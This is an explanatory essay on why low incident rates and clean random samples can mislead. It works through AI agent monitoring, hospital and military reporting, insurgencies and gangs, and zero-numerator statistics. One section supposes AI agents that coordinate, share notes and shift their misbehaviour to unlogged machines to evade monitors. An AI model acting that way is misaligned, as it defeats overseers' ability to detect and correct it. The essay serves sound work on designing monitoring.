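# Whether low incident rates can hide organised misbehaviour, and the limits of monitoring by sampling

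## What does a low incident rate measure?

An incident rate is a count of recorded misbehaviour or harm divided by some measure of activity, such as thefts per employee, drug errors per thousand patient days, or flagged sessions per million sessions of an AI system. Organisations use these rates to judge how safe or honest their operations are. Few can examine everything, so they usually calculate the rate from a sample or from whatever people chose to report. A low rate may mean that little is going wrong, or that observers miss most of what goes wrong. The second possibility is a particular worry where the people or machines being observed could work together to avoid detection.

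Suppose two warehouses, each with 500 staff, both recorded two thefts last year. In the first, clerks count the stock every night and trace every shortfall, so two is close to the true number. In the second, nobody has counted the stock since spring. Staff there took goods about 200 times, and a manager happened to walk in on two of those thefts. Someone comparing the warehouses can't tell them apart from the annual figures alone and also needs to know how each count was produced.

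### From act to record

An incident is an act of misbehaviour that somebody noticed and recorded, so the 198 unseen thefts in the second warehouse were not incidents. Prevalence is the share of all activities that involve misbehaviour, whether or not anyone notices it. An incident rate measures prevalence only to the extent that people notice and record misbehaviour.

AI monitoring is a convenient example because its steps are easy to separate. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Each run leaves a transcript of the agent's instructions, its actions, the results its tools returned and, where the company keeps it, the model's written reasoning. A monitor is a person or another AI model that reads transcripts or logs and flags suspected misbehaviour. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre,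 2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI built for its own coding agents. It reviews sessions after they end and passes suspicious cases to people.

Suppose a company runs N sessions in a year, and a share p of them involve misbehaviour. A misbehaving session has some chance c of lying within what the monitoring can look at at all (coverage). If it does, it has a chance q that somebody or something actually examines it (the sampling rate). An examiner who has it on the screen recognises the misbehaviour with probability s (sensitivity), and a recognised case ends up in the records with probability r. Each chance applies to what survived the step before, so they multiply:

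expected recorded incidents = N × p × c × q × s × r

For example, if the company runs 10 million sessions in a year and 1,000 involve misbehaviour, p is 0.0001. Coverage of 0.8 means that monitoring covers 800 of the sessions with misbehaviour. The company examines one covered session in a hundred (q = 0.01), which leaves 8. Examiners recognise half of these (s = 0.5), and nine in ten recognised cases are recorded (r = 0.9), so the expected count is 3.6. The actual count will vary from year to year, but the annual summary would show about three or four incidents in 10 million sessions, when 1,000 had occurred.

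The count can fall further without any change in the company's procedures. The factor c is the chance that monitoring covers a *misbehaving* session, and it equals the share of all sessions covered only if misbehaviour is spread evenly. If all 1,000 bad sessions are in the uncovered fifth, both c and the count are zero. The company could still truthfully say that it covers 80 percent of sessions, and it would find none of the bad ones even if it raised its sampling rate from one in a hundred to every covered session.

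The same arithmetic governs trends. Starting from 3.6, very different developments cut the expected count in half:

| What changed | Factor | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many sessions involve misbehaviour | p from 0.0001 to 0.00005 | 1.8 |
| Half of the misbehaviour in view moves to machines that keep no logs | c from 0.8 to 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Examiners read half as many sessions | q from 0.01 to 0.005 | 1.8 |
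| Misbehaviour takes a form that examiners recognise half as often | s from 0.5 to 0.25 | 1.8 |
| Examiners write up half as many of the cases they recognise | r from 0.9 to 0.45 | 1.8 |
| Misbehaviour doubles, and examiners read a quarter as many sessions | p to 0.0002, q to 0.0025 | 1.8 |

Only the first row is good news, and in the last row things have become twice as bad.

A careful company can correct part of this by choosing a better denominator. In the example, it examined 80,000 sessions (one in a hundred of the 8 million covered), and 3.6 incidents in 80,000 is 4.5 per 100,000. That is much closer to the true prevalence of 10 per 100,000 than 3.6 in ten million is. Dividing by the sessions examined removes the effect of the sampling rate, but it doesn't correct for unrecognised incidents or missing records, and it assumes that the unseen sessions resemble those examined.

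An unchecked count can also overstate how many genuine cases examiners found, because real records include false alarms, which the identity leaves out. If examiners wrongly recorded one innocent session in 10,000, the 80,000 examined sessions would yield about 8 false records alongside the 3.6 true ones. A small number of reports doesn't prove that there is hidden misbehaviour, or that there is none.

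### What under-reporting looks like when somebody measures it

In most organisations nobody knows p, so nobody can say how much the other factors remove. Hospitals are an exception. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice compared what happened to patients with what hospitals recorded. For its 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, inspectors identified harm events in a nationally representative sample of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that mainly serves older people, then asked the hospitals for the matching incident reports. Harm events are not always anybody's fault, but they enter the records the same way misbehaviour does.

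All 189 hospitals in the survey had an incident reporting system, but those systems captured about 14 percent of the events. According to administrators, staff had not perceived roughly six in ten of all events as reportable, and another quarter were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not in this case. If staff recognised that last group but did not record it, they recognised about 39 percent of all events (s = 0.39) and recorded about 36 percent of those (r = 0.36). Multiplying the two, as in the identity, gives 0.14. Nurses and doctors were at the bedside throughout, so a shortage of observers accounts for hardly any of the unrecorded events.

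HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) reports that 27 percent of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in the first study and 25 percent in the second, which covered patients discharged a decade later, in October 2018. The share of harm events that hospitals failed to capture fell from 86 percent to 49 percent, so the chance that a harm event was recorded rose more than threefold while the rate of harm barely changed. The two capture figures are not fully comparable, because the later one also counts events captured by surveillance systems other than incident reports. Even so, a board that watched only its own incident count over those years could easily have concluded that care was getting much more dangerous.

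According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, hospitals missed many events because they defined harm narrowly, so staff often did not consider an event to be harm. The count shrinks further each time incidents are reported to another body. Of the 94 events that hospitals captured in the 2018 sample, federal or state rules required them to report 15 to an outside authority, and HHS OIG found that they had reported 5. A state regulator, a hospital board and a head nurse can each correctly count the incidents they know about and still have totals that differ about tenfold.

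Capture can also differ between hospitals, and between units within them, in the same year, which makes their incident rates hard to compare. Amy Edmondson encountered this problem in a 1996 study of eight hospital units, where she expected better-led units to make fewer drug errors. According to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and the rates were higher where staff thought better of their nurse manager. The correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.74.

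Either good managers cause errors or their staff disclose errors more readily, and two correlations in the paper help to decide between these explanations. For errors that came to light only through voluntary reports, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. For errors that investigators also found by reading patients' charts, where a nurse's willingness to speak matters less, it dropped to 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that her manager made her feel "on trial". The study covered only eight units, and Edmondson herself held that her data could not separate actual errors from detected ones. She did not claim that the open units were safer, but the study does support the view that a low rate can result from fear.

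A much larger data set gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed England's national reporting system, whose figures regulators were using to assess hospitals. Reports from acute hospitals had grown from 66,931 in 2003 to 2005 to more than a million in 2013, as the system spread and staff became more willing to use it. Comparing hospitals within a single year, they found practically no correlation between a hospital's reporting rate and its mortality (−0.01), and no significant correlation with patients' ratings of their care. More importantly, the rate had no significant link to how many staff said they had seen an incident in the past month. It was somewhat higher where staff said their hospital encouraged reporting (0.26) and somewhat lower where they said it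 punished those involved (−0.18).

The correlations are weak, and overall mortality is a crude measure of safety, so the study does not show that reporting rates are uninformative. Howell and colleagues still advise against using these rates to judge a hospital's safety, and a regulator would probably struggle to justify doing so from these figures.

The US armed forces have measured prevalence and reports separately for more than a decade. Every two years the military surveys its members in confidence about sexual assault in the past year, and it also counts the reports that victims make to the authorities. The survey reaches people whether or not they reported, so it gives an estimate of prevalence that does not pass through the reporting system. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Sexual Assault in the Military Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets the two series side by side:

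| Year | Estimated victims (survey) | Service members who reported | Reports as share of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 26,000 | 2,828 | 11% |
| 2014 | 20,300 | 4,744 | 23% |
| 2016 | 14,900 | 4,794 | 32% |
| 2018 | 20,500 | 6,053 | 30% |
| 2021 (new survey measure) | 35,900 | 7,260 | 20% |
| 2023 | 29,000 | 7,266 | 25% |
| 2025 | 20,500 | 6,843 | 33% |

The survey questions changed in 2021, so the last three rows are comparable only with one another. Between 2012 and 2016 reports rose by 70 percent while the estimated number of victims fell by 43 percent. An official who saw only the reports would have got the direction of the change wrong. If the 2016 figures had come first and the 2012 figures second, reports would have fallen by two fifths while the estimated number of victims rose by three quarters, and the reports alone would have looked like a success. From 2021 to 2023 the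 number of reports stayed level while the estimated number of victims fell by about 7,000.

The count of reports can rise and fall with the number of victims. From 2016 to 2018, the share of victims who reported hardly changed, and reports and estimated victims rose together. But only the survey makes it possible to tell such a period from one in which the count misleads, and the survey's estimate is itself uncertain. In 2016 the military invited more than 735,000 people to take part and 24 percent replied, as Cronk noted in *Sexual Assaults in Military Drop, Reporting Goes Up, Annual Report Reveals*, so the estimate depends on statistical weighting to account for people who didn't reply. The shares in the table are also approximate, since a report may concern an assault from an earlier year of service. The Department of War has separate goals of lowering prevalence and raising the share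 of victims who report. These push the count of reports in opposite directions, so it could stay the same even if the department fully achieved both.

### Scattered and organised misbehaviour

Hospitals missed 86 percent of harm events, and busy staff with a narrow idea of what counts as harm were enough to cause this. A large gap between what happens and what is recorded is therefore not, by itself, a sign that anyone is hiding anything.

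Organised misbehaviour is misbehaviour by several actors who share information, divide work or act on a common plan. Misbehaviour is scattered when the actors misbehave independently of each other. The 1,000 misbehaving sessions might come from 1,000 unrelated agents that each misbehaved once, for example by skipping a test and claiming it had passed. Or they might come from 40 agents with 25 sessions each, which pass notes to one another and work towards something that none of them could do alone. With the same coverage, sampling, sensitivity and recording, the expected count is 3.6 in both cases, because the identity counts acts regardless of who commits them or why.

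However, those three or four records may be separate cut corners, which are small faults the company can fix one at a time, or they may be fragments of a joint plan. The fragments can look just as small, because each transcript covers a single agent's run and an examiner who reads it alone sees one agent doing one slightly odd thing. The incident count is the same in either case, so anyone who reads only the count will treat the two cases alike.

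The factors may also change. If a thousand agents misbehave independently, their misbehaviour is very unlikely to fall entirely within the fifth of sessions that monitoring doesn't cover, unless something about those sessions invites it. In a group, only one member needs to discover which machines keep no logs and tell the others. Coverage can then drop from 0.8 to zero for the whole group at once, while the company still reports 80 percent. But a workforce that isn't misbehaving also produces a count of zero, and if such well-hidden groups are rare, this is far more often the explanation.

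## How can an organised group be present where few incidents are seen?

Historians, soldiers and economists have worked out how some organised groups operated in places with few recorded incidents. Some groups controlled a place so firmly that they had nobody left to fight. Others frightened witnesses into silence, held back an attack until they were ready, or stopped the everyday violence that would have drawn the police. The cases below come from wars and organised crime.

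### Control without contest

In 1957 South Vietnam was officially at peace. The war between France and the communist-led Viet Minh was over, and when Bernard Fall came back to look at the South, people told him the situation was fine. Fall was a French citizen who had fought in the Resistance as a teenager. Moir (2017), in *Bernard Fall and Vietnamese Revolutionary Warfare in Indochina*, considers him possibly the most competent analyst of the region then writing in English.

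In a 1965 article for US naval officers, *The Theory and Practice of Insurgency and Counterinsurgency*, Fall describes noticing newspaper obituaries of village chiefs (the passage is reprinted in a 2010 blog post on counterinsurgency, *Basics of COIN Part 6*). About one appeared each day, and the papers blamed the deaths on "bandits" or "unknown elements". Fall marked a year's deaths on a map, counted about 452, and found that they clustered in certain areas, as did other attacks that people blamed on bandits.

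By most standards 452 was a low number. Fall put the number of villages in the country at about 16,000, so fewer than three in a hundred lost a chief that year. He found the deaths in the daily press, so they had not been hidden. Reporters knew that each death was a killing but missed that it belonged to a campaign. The total could not have revealed the campaign, but the same records could have, because the victims all held the same office and died in the same areas.

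When Fall showed his map to the interior minister, Nguyen Huu Chau, the minister brought out his own, which marked both the dead chiefs and the communist cells in South Vietnam. Part of the government therefore already knew what the official picture left out. Fall then checked his findings against complaints that the communists had sent to the International Control Commission, which supervised the ceasefire. The communists alleged violations by Americans and South Vietnamese in the villages, and the places they named matched the places with many attacks. Fall inferred that the guerrillas were connected to the people who gathered information for the complaints. This match is weaker evidence than the minister's map, because government troops may simply have committed more abuses where there was more violence.

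Fall says that the communists killed 4,000 minor officials in the year to April 1961, or 11 a day, and had killed about 10,000 village chiefs by the time Americans recognised the problem. His totals are rough, and he was speaking after events had proved him right. But he says he was already warning of the problem in early 1958, when the killings were still few enough to be mistaken for crime.

In another part of the article, which the blog Isegoria reproduces, Fall argued that a takeover needs so little violence because guerrillas mostly fight to set up a rival system of control over the population. They have to kill some soldiers, and above all those of their own people who work with the enemy, but killing "always remained the minor aspect". Once a village pays its taxes to the guerrillas and takes its disputes to them, they have little reason to kill anyone there, so the number of incidents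 falls because they have won.

In *The Logic of Violence*, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas turned this kind of observation into a general theory. Civil war breaks up a state's monopoly of force, and he describes the result as a messy patchwork of areas that the government controls, areas that the insurgents control, and areas in between. His theory concerns selective violence, which punishes particular people for what they have supposedly done, as when an armed group executes a suspected informer. To know whom to punish, the group depends on local people to denounce their neighbours, which they do only if they expect the group to protect them from revenge.

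That gives the theory its predictions. Where one side has total control, hardly anyone dares to help the other, so there is almost nobody to punish. Where the two sides are evenly matched, people keep quiet because either side could come back for them. Selective violence should therefore peak where one side dominates without being fully secure, as a review from Air University Press explains. Kalyvas divides a country at war into five zones:

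| Zone | Selective violence the theory predicts |
|---|---|
| Total government control | Little or none |
| Dominant but incomplete government control | Much, mostly by the government |
| Evenly contested | Little or none |
| Dominant but incomplete insurgent control | Much, mostly by the insurgents |
| Total insurgent control | Little or none |

An official who knows only that nobody has executed an informer in a district this year can't tell whether the government runs it, the insurgents run it, or neither does. Adding battles and indiscriminate killings to the count would help identify the contested districts, but the first and last rows, which the official most needs to tell apart, would still look the same.

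Kalyvas tested the theory on the civil war of the 1940s in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece. He studied about seventy villages, according to his report for the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, *The Dynamics of Violence in Civil War*. The population was ethnically homogeneous, so ethnic hatred could not explain why some villages suffered more than others. He reconstructed the course of the war in each village from interviews, court archives and written histories, and checked whether the violence occurred where the theory predicted, given the level of control. The results broadly supported the theory, although its predictions were wrong for some villages. Old people who remember killings in their village may, for that reason, also remember control there as insecure. Such a bias would be hard to remove and would make the theory look better than it is.

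Evidence from other wars fits the model less closely. Kalyvas's later review, *Micro Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (2012), discusses studies that challenge or refine the model as well as studies that test it. In Israel, the West Bank and Gaza between 1987 and 2005, Palestinian violence followed the predicted pattern, but Israel used selective violence more often where Palestinians had greater control. The table therefore helps explain why calm can be ambiguous, but it is a poor tool for working out who controls a particular village.

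### Silenced witnesses

Later in the same Vietnamese conflict, Time magazine reported that guerrillas had beheaded seven peasants west of Saigon for informing on them and had left the heads on sticks beside the hut where they died, evidently so that other people would see.

Official records include the seven murders but not the reports that other villagers then decide not to make. Suppose 200 people in the area each had a one in ten chance of telling the authorities something useful in a given year. The authorities could expect about 20 reports. If the murders cut that chance to one in a hundred, they could expect only two. The murders would add seven to the incident count once, but the missing reports would lower it by about 18 every year for as long as people stayed afraid.

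Better definitions and training can help hospital staff who don't realise that an event is reportable, but they won't help a villager who has seen the heads, because he already knows what he ought to report and is afraid to do so. The fear also occurs where the group is present, so reports go missing from exactly the places the authorities most need to hear about. In terms of the identity, a group that silences witnesses lowers the chance of recording (r) for its own acts and leaves it unchanged for everyone else's.

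An official can partly check for this by tracking what residents report. David Kilcullen, who advised the American command in Iraq on counterinsurgency, recommended counting the tips that people volunteer and checking how many prove accurate. He also compared the number of roadside bombs that residents reported with the number that troops found. If attacks fall while accurate tips keep coming, residents are probably still willing to talk and have less to report. If attacks and tips both dwindle, the official learns much less, because peace and fear would both have that effect.

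### Waiting

A group may also be able to attack but choose to wait. In August 2022 and again in May 2023, Israel fought briefly against Islamic Jihad, the smaller of the two main armed groups in Gaza. Hamas, which governed the territory, stayed out of both conflicts. On 7 October 2023, Hamas led thousands of attackers into Israel, and they killed about 1,200 people. The Israeli military's inquiries, published in February 2025, found that its intelligence officers had believed Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. The military had also obtained versions of Hamas's plan for a mass attack, but judged that Hamas could not carry it out.

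The officers correctly observed Hamas's restraint but misread the reason for it. Hamas would have stayed out of those two rounds whether it was deterred or preparing to attack, so its restraint could hardly help anyone tell which was true. The captured plan could have helped, since Hamas had a reason to write and rehearse it only if it was preparing to attack. Still, armies draw up many plans they never carry out, and the decision looks easier in hindsight than it was at the time.

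A Brazilian prison gang held back in a different way. The Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC, "First Capital Command") took over the prisons of São Paulo state and then much of the drug trade outside them. *Pax Monopolista and Crime* (Biderman, De Mello and colleagues, 2018) describes its power over the police as a threat to kill officers and start prison rebellions. The PCC carried out that threat in May 2006, allegedly because the prison authority had decided to move some PCC commanders to a maximum-security facility. Its members launched coordinated attacks on the security forces across the state, and more than 150 people died in the attacks and the police retaliation.

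After that the police and the gang quickly settled into a truce, which held until 2012. The PCC kept the ability to attack, and everyone concerned knew it, so it seldom had to. Unlike Hamas, it was not preparing for a particular day. The low number of attacks on police officers in 2008 did not mean that the gang had grown weak.

### A gang that keeps the peace

Between 1999 and 2013, the homicide rate in the city of São Paulo fell from almost 50 per 100,000 inhabitants to 10. During much of that time the PCC, a gang, was spreading through the city's favelas, poor settlements where people have no formal title to their homes and the state is barely present. By 2009 it was in 77 percent of them, according to Biderman and colleagues' measure. Many people suspected that the gang had helped reduce the killing.

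The PCC had reasons to limit violence, because it sold drugs wholesale to street dealers, who lose money and attract the police when they fight over corners. Its best-known motto was "peace amongst criminals". It forbade killing without its permission, which its leaders usually gave from prison, and it ran tribunals to settle disputes. Brazilian researchers have described the gang as a regulator of violence, and Pantaleão argues that its dominance even helped local economies grow.

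Biderman and colleagues tried to measure the gang's effect on crime. They had police reports with map coordinates, the borders of 1,032 favelas, and the text of calls to an anonymous crime hotline. They dated the gang's arrival in a favela from the first calls there that mentioned "PCC" or "Partido" (the Party, its name for itself). This gave them 510 favelas that the gang entered between February 2005 and September 2009. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in reported violent crime after the gang entered a favela with the change in favelas it entered earlier or later.

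The answer depends heavily on what they compare:

| Comparison | Change in reported violent crimes per favela per month |
|---|---|
| Favelas with the PCC against favelas without it | +0.131 |
| Each favela before and after the PCC's arrival | −0.126 |
| The same, allowing for a general trend over time | −0.083 |
| Also allowing for different trends in more and less violent favelas | −0.102 |
| Also allowing for changes in property crime | −0.099 |

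The first row is positive because the PCC went into the more violent favelas first. The other rows, which compare each favela with itself over time, are negative. Biderman and colleagues take the last row as their main result. The average favela in the sample had 0.935 reported violent crimes a month in 2005, so the drop is about 11 percent, or roughly one fewer crime every ten months. With more controls it shrinks to 9 percent, though they report 8 percent in the paper's introduction. They found no clear effect on property crime.

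Reported crime would also fall if witnesses were silenced. People in a favela that the PCC runs may be afraid to call the police, or may take their complaint to the gang's tribunal instead. Biderman and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They looked at homicides alone, because a killing is harder to keep out of the records than a beating. The estimated effect was a 16 percent fall, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. They also used surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime and whether they reported it. Favela residents had not become less willing to report over those years, either in absolute terms or compared with the rest of the city. The surveys don't separate favelas with the PCC from those without, so they can't show for certain that reporting held up where the gang was present. But the gang was in most favelas by the end of the period,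 and a large drop in reporting would probably have shown up.

The hotline is also a weak measure of the PCC's presence. A caller might name the PCC to get a rival into trouble, and more callers would have known the name after heavy news coverage of the attacks of May 2006. In the two months after the attacks, the share of sampled favelas with a recorded PCC presence rose from 46 to 74 percent, probably in part because of the publicity.

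Even if the estimate is right, it explains very little of the decline in violence across São Paulo as a whole. The 510 favelas and their immediate surroundings accounted for about 12 percent of the city's violent crime. An 11 percent reduction there would lower the city's total by a little over 1 percent, while the homicide rate fell by about 80 percent. The PCC may also have reduced violence elsewhere in the city, which the study did not measure. However, the decline began before the gang expanded, and policymakers credit a series of state government measures. Freire estimated the effect of these measures in *Evaluating the Effect of Homicide Prevention Strategies in São Paulo, Brazil* by comparing the state with a synthetic version of itself built from other states. An analysis across the state's municipalities, which used the number of PCC attacks in May 2006 as a measure of the gang's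 strength, found no statistical evidence that the gang played a relevant part in the decline.

The claim that the PCC caused the fall in violence is therefore disputed, and the study supports at most a modest effect inside the favelas. There is much better evidence that violence fell as the gang grew. Whichever explanation is correct, a mayor who took falling violence as a sign that organised crime was in retreat would have been wrong.

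### What Fall and Kilcullen looked at instead

Kilcullen regards incident counts as one of the biggest mistakes in assessing a counterinsurgency. *Measuring Effectiveness in Counterinsurgency*, from the security association ASIS, gives two of his reasons: more troops will experience more incidents, and the level of violence does not necessarily show which side is winning. Suppose a unit sends out 20 patrols a month and insurgents attack one patrol in ten. It records two attacks. With reinforcements it sends out 100 patrols and records ten attacks, although the roads are no more dangerous than before. If it then withdraws to its base, it records none, even though the insurgents are now unopposed in the district.

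The same problem worried people outside the army. In 2009, as American and allied troops prepared to move into Taliban-held areas, a writer at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) advised against judging the coming year by the level of violence, because casualties were bound to rise. Even a rate per patrol would not show who governs a district where patrols meet no resistance.

Fall preferred to look at taxes. To collect them regularly, a group has to know who lives in a village, send someone to collect, and be able to punish those who refuse. It keeps doing this when there is no fighting, so this sign of its presence remains after it wins. Fall applied the method to South Vietnam using American aid officials' figures for March to May 1963. The communists were collecting taxes formally, with receipts and tax declarations, in 27 of 45 provinces, and informally in ten more areas. Only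 three provinces had no reported communist tax collection. CNAS's *ISIS and the Logic of Anarchy* (2015) quotes Fall's general point that a country under subversion is being "out-administered" rather than outfought.

Kilcullen judged how safe a road was by the price of goods that had to travel on it. A banana grower might pay a driver ten cents to take a load to market on a safe road, but if the road is dangerous, the driver wants extra for the risk and the bananas cost more. The buyer doesn't have to report anything, or even know why the price went up. In Indonesia, he noticed that people were travelling into the city in the evening to sleep, when he would have expected them to come in the morning to work. He concluded that the surrounding countryside was unsafe at night.

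Analysts who studied Anbar province in Iraq proposed the ratio of attacks that each side initiates as a better measure than the total number of attacks. *Basics of COIN Part 6* explains that the total misleads because insurgents attack more while they are taking an area and less once they have it. It therefore treats a drop in violence that follows neither a military operation nor a political settlement as a likely sign that the insurgents are in control. This is probably too strong as a general rule, because fighting can also stop when insurgents run out of money or men, or move elsewhere.

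None of these signs is reliable on its own. Ben Connable of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the US military, pointed out in the same ASIS article that a farmer may drive a road he believes to be mined because he has to sell his crop, so traffic can be a sign of need as much as of safety. If ordinary people can move freely, insurgents may be able to as well. Where a single group controls a road completely, nobody attacks the lorries, and transport may be cheap unless the group charges a toll. An analyst can judge from the price how dangerous the road is, but still has to find out who made it safe. Taxes are more useful for that, because somebody receives them. Kilcullen held that no standard list of measures exists and that analysts have to learn what is normal in each place. He also warned that an enemy who knows which measures officials publish can manipulate them.

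### How often is calm false?

People still write about South Vietnam in 1957 and Gaza in 2023 because the calm there turned out to be misleading. They rarely write about places that were calm because few people there wanted to kill anyone. The two cases show that an organised group can be present where incidents are rare, and they explain how. They can't show how often this happens, because the accounts would be the same whether one quiet place in two hid such a group or one in ten thousand.

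The Greek and Brazilian studies are better in this respect. Kalyvas reconstructed the war in villages across the region, violent or not, and Biderman and colleagues began with more than a thousand favelas, so neither study selected places because their calm was known to be false. But Greece was at civil war, and everybody in São Paulo knew that the PCC existed. In such settings, the chance that an organised group controls a quiet village or favela may be high. That does not justify assuming the same chance in a place where nobody has found any sign of a group.

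Fall did have such signs. He started from several hundred obituaries of men who had held the same job, not from the thought that South Vietnam was suspiciously quiet. He drew his conclusion after seeing where the men had died and comparing his map with the minister's.

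## How much misbehaviour can a sample with no incidents rule out?

Suppose the company with 10 million sessions a year picks 100,000 transcripts at random, and its examiners read them all and find no misbehaviour. There could still be misbehaviour in the other 9.9 million, but the examiners can work out how common it would have to be for a clean sample to be surprising.

### The rule of three

If a share p of transcripts involves misbehaviour, a random transcript is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent picks are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If one transcript in 100,000 is bad, 100,000 picks all come up clean 37 percent of the time, so a clean sample would be nothing unusual. The chance shrinks as p grows. By convention, statisticians set the limit at the p for which it has shrunk to 5 percent:

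(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is p = 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n independent random checks find nothing, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

For the company, 3/100,000 is 0.003 percent, or 300 out of 10 million transcripts. After reading 100,000 of them and finding nothing, it still can't rule out 300 bad ones.

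Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from that article. An established contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a serious reaction. The rule gives a ceiling of 3/167, or 1.8 percent, so the new agent could still be twelve times as dangerous as the old one. To bring the ceiling down to the old agent's rate, doctors would need 2,000 patients without a reaction. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

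The 95 percent describes how often the method works. If twenty companies each had 300 bad transcripts among 10 million, and each read 100,000 at random, about one would find nothing. Software sometimes gives a higher ceiling for the same data, about 3.7/n, or 370 transcripts in 10 million. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that the usual two-sided 95 percent interval gives 97.5 percent confidence when the count is zero.

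This holds only if the examiners pick at random from all the transcripts they want to draw conclusions about. If monitoring covers only 8 million of the 10 million sessions, a clean sample limits the bad transcripts among those 8 million to 240 but puts no limit on the number among the other 2 million. The picks also have to be independent. A company that reads every transcript from a few randomly chosen machines has many transcripts but few independent picks, which matters if misbehaviour clusters on certain machines.

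The ceiling of 3/n also depends on examiners recognising misbehaviour whenever they see it. If they recognise it with probability s, each pick produces a finding with probability p × s, and the ceiling on p becomes 3/(n × s). With s = 0.5, the ceiling doubles to 600 transcripts. For a form of misbehaviour that examiners recognise one time in a hundred, it is 30,000. Examiners can't learn the value of s from the clean sample.

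Finally, applying the result to next year means assuming that the rate stays the same. If the company replaces its model in January, the ceiling of 300 applies only to the old model.

### Ruling out the last few

The rule of three treats transcripts as an endless supply, but the company has a fixed number and could in principle read them all. If it reads a random share f of them, each bad transcript escapes with probability 1 − f, and D bad ones all escape with probability close to (1 − f)^D. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the share it must read to rule out D or more bad transcripts:

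f = 1 − 0.05^(1/D)

If examiners recognise only half of what they read, a bad transcript escapes with probability 1 − f/2, and the required share doubles.

| Bad transcripts to rule out, among 10 million | Share to read if s = 1 | Share to read if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 1 | 95% | Not possible |

Reading the first 100,000 transcripts lowers the ceiling on bad transcripts to 300. Lowering it from 300 to 10 means reading another 2.5 million. To rule out even a single bad transcript, the company has to read 9.5 million in all, which is nearly every transcript.

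If examiners spot a bad transcript only half the time (s = 0.5), reading everything once isn't enough to rule out four bad transcripts, because they would miss all four 6 percent of the time. A second reading helps only if the second reader can catch transcripts the first one missed. Running the same AI monitor twice would probably add little, since it is likely to miss much the same transcripts both times.

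### From a ceiling to an estimate

A clean sample gives no reason to believe that there are 300 bad transcripts. The sample would always be clean if there were none, 90 percent of the time if there were 10, 37 percent of the time if there were 100, and only 5 percent of the time if there were 300. When a critic warns of "up to 300 undetected cases", that figure mostly reflects how many transcripts the company read.

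In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson object that decision makers also want to know the most likely risk, which is much closer to zero than the ceiling is. They propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which comes to 40 bad transcripts for the company. They also point out that the result becomes more pessimistic as analysts combine more ceilings, because the true rates are unlikely to all be at their ceilings at once.

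Their estimate is reasonable as a single number, but it is less convincing when they use it to judge whether a change has worked. In one of their examples, about 1 in 100 sepsis deaths nationally is avoidable, and a hospital that has changed its procedures sees no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. The formula gives a risk of 0.8 percent, which they count as an improvement on 1 percent. But a hospital whose risk was still 1 percent would get the same result about 60 percent of the time.

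Bayesian statisticians handle the problem by stating their belief about the rate before seeing the sample. The Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution is a convenient way to express that belief. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it works as if the analyst had already seen *a* + *b* transcripts, *a* of them bad. After *n* more transcripts with no findings, the belief becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*), with mean *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

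Analysts who want to keep their own opinions out of the result often choose a prior that is meant to express none. Winkler and colleagues show that this doesn't work when the count is zero, because several such priors are in common use and they give different answers. Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, gives almost exactly the rule of three. Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives a ceiling about a third lower. Both also put half their probability on rates above 50 percent, which is absurd because nobody who runs a coding agent believes it is as likely as not to misbehave in most of its sessions.

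They therefore recommend an informative prior, based on what the analyst actually knows. Suppose the company's previous model misbehaved in about one session in 100,000, and the company expects the new one to be similar. It might choose Beta(1, 99,999), which counts for about as much as a further 100,000 clean transcripts. The same sample then supports quite a range of numbers:

| Method, after 100,000 clean transcripts | Bad transcripts among 10 million |
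|---|---|
| Rule of three, 95% ceiling | 300 |
| Beta(1, 1) prior, 95% ceiling | 300 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, 95% ceiling | 190 |
| Beta(1, 99,999) prior, 95% ceiling | 150 |
| Beta(1, 1) prior, mean | 100 |
| Beta(1, 99,999) prior, mean | 50 |
| Quigley and colleagues' estimate | 40 |
| Observed rate | 0 |

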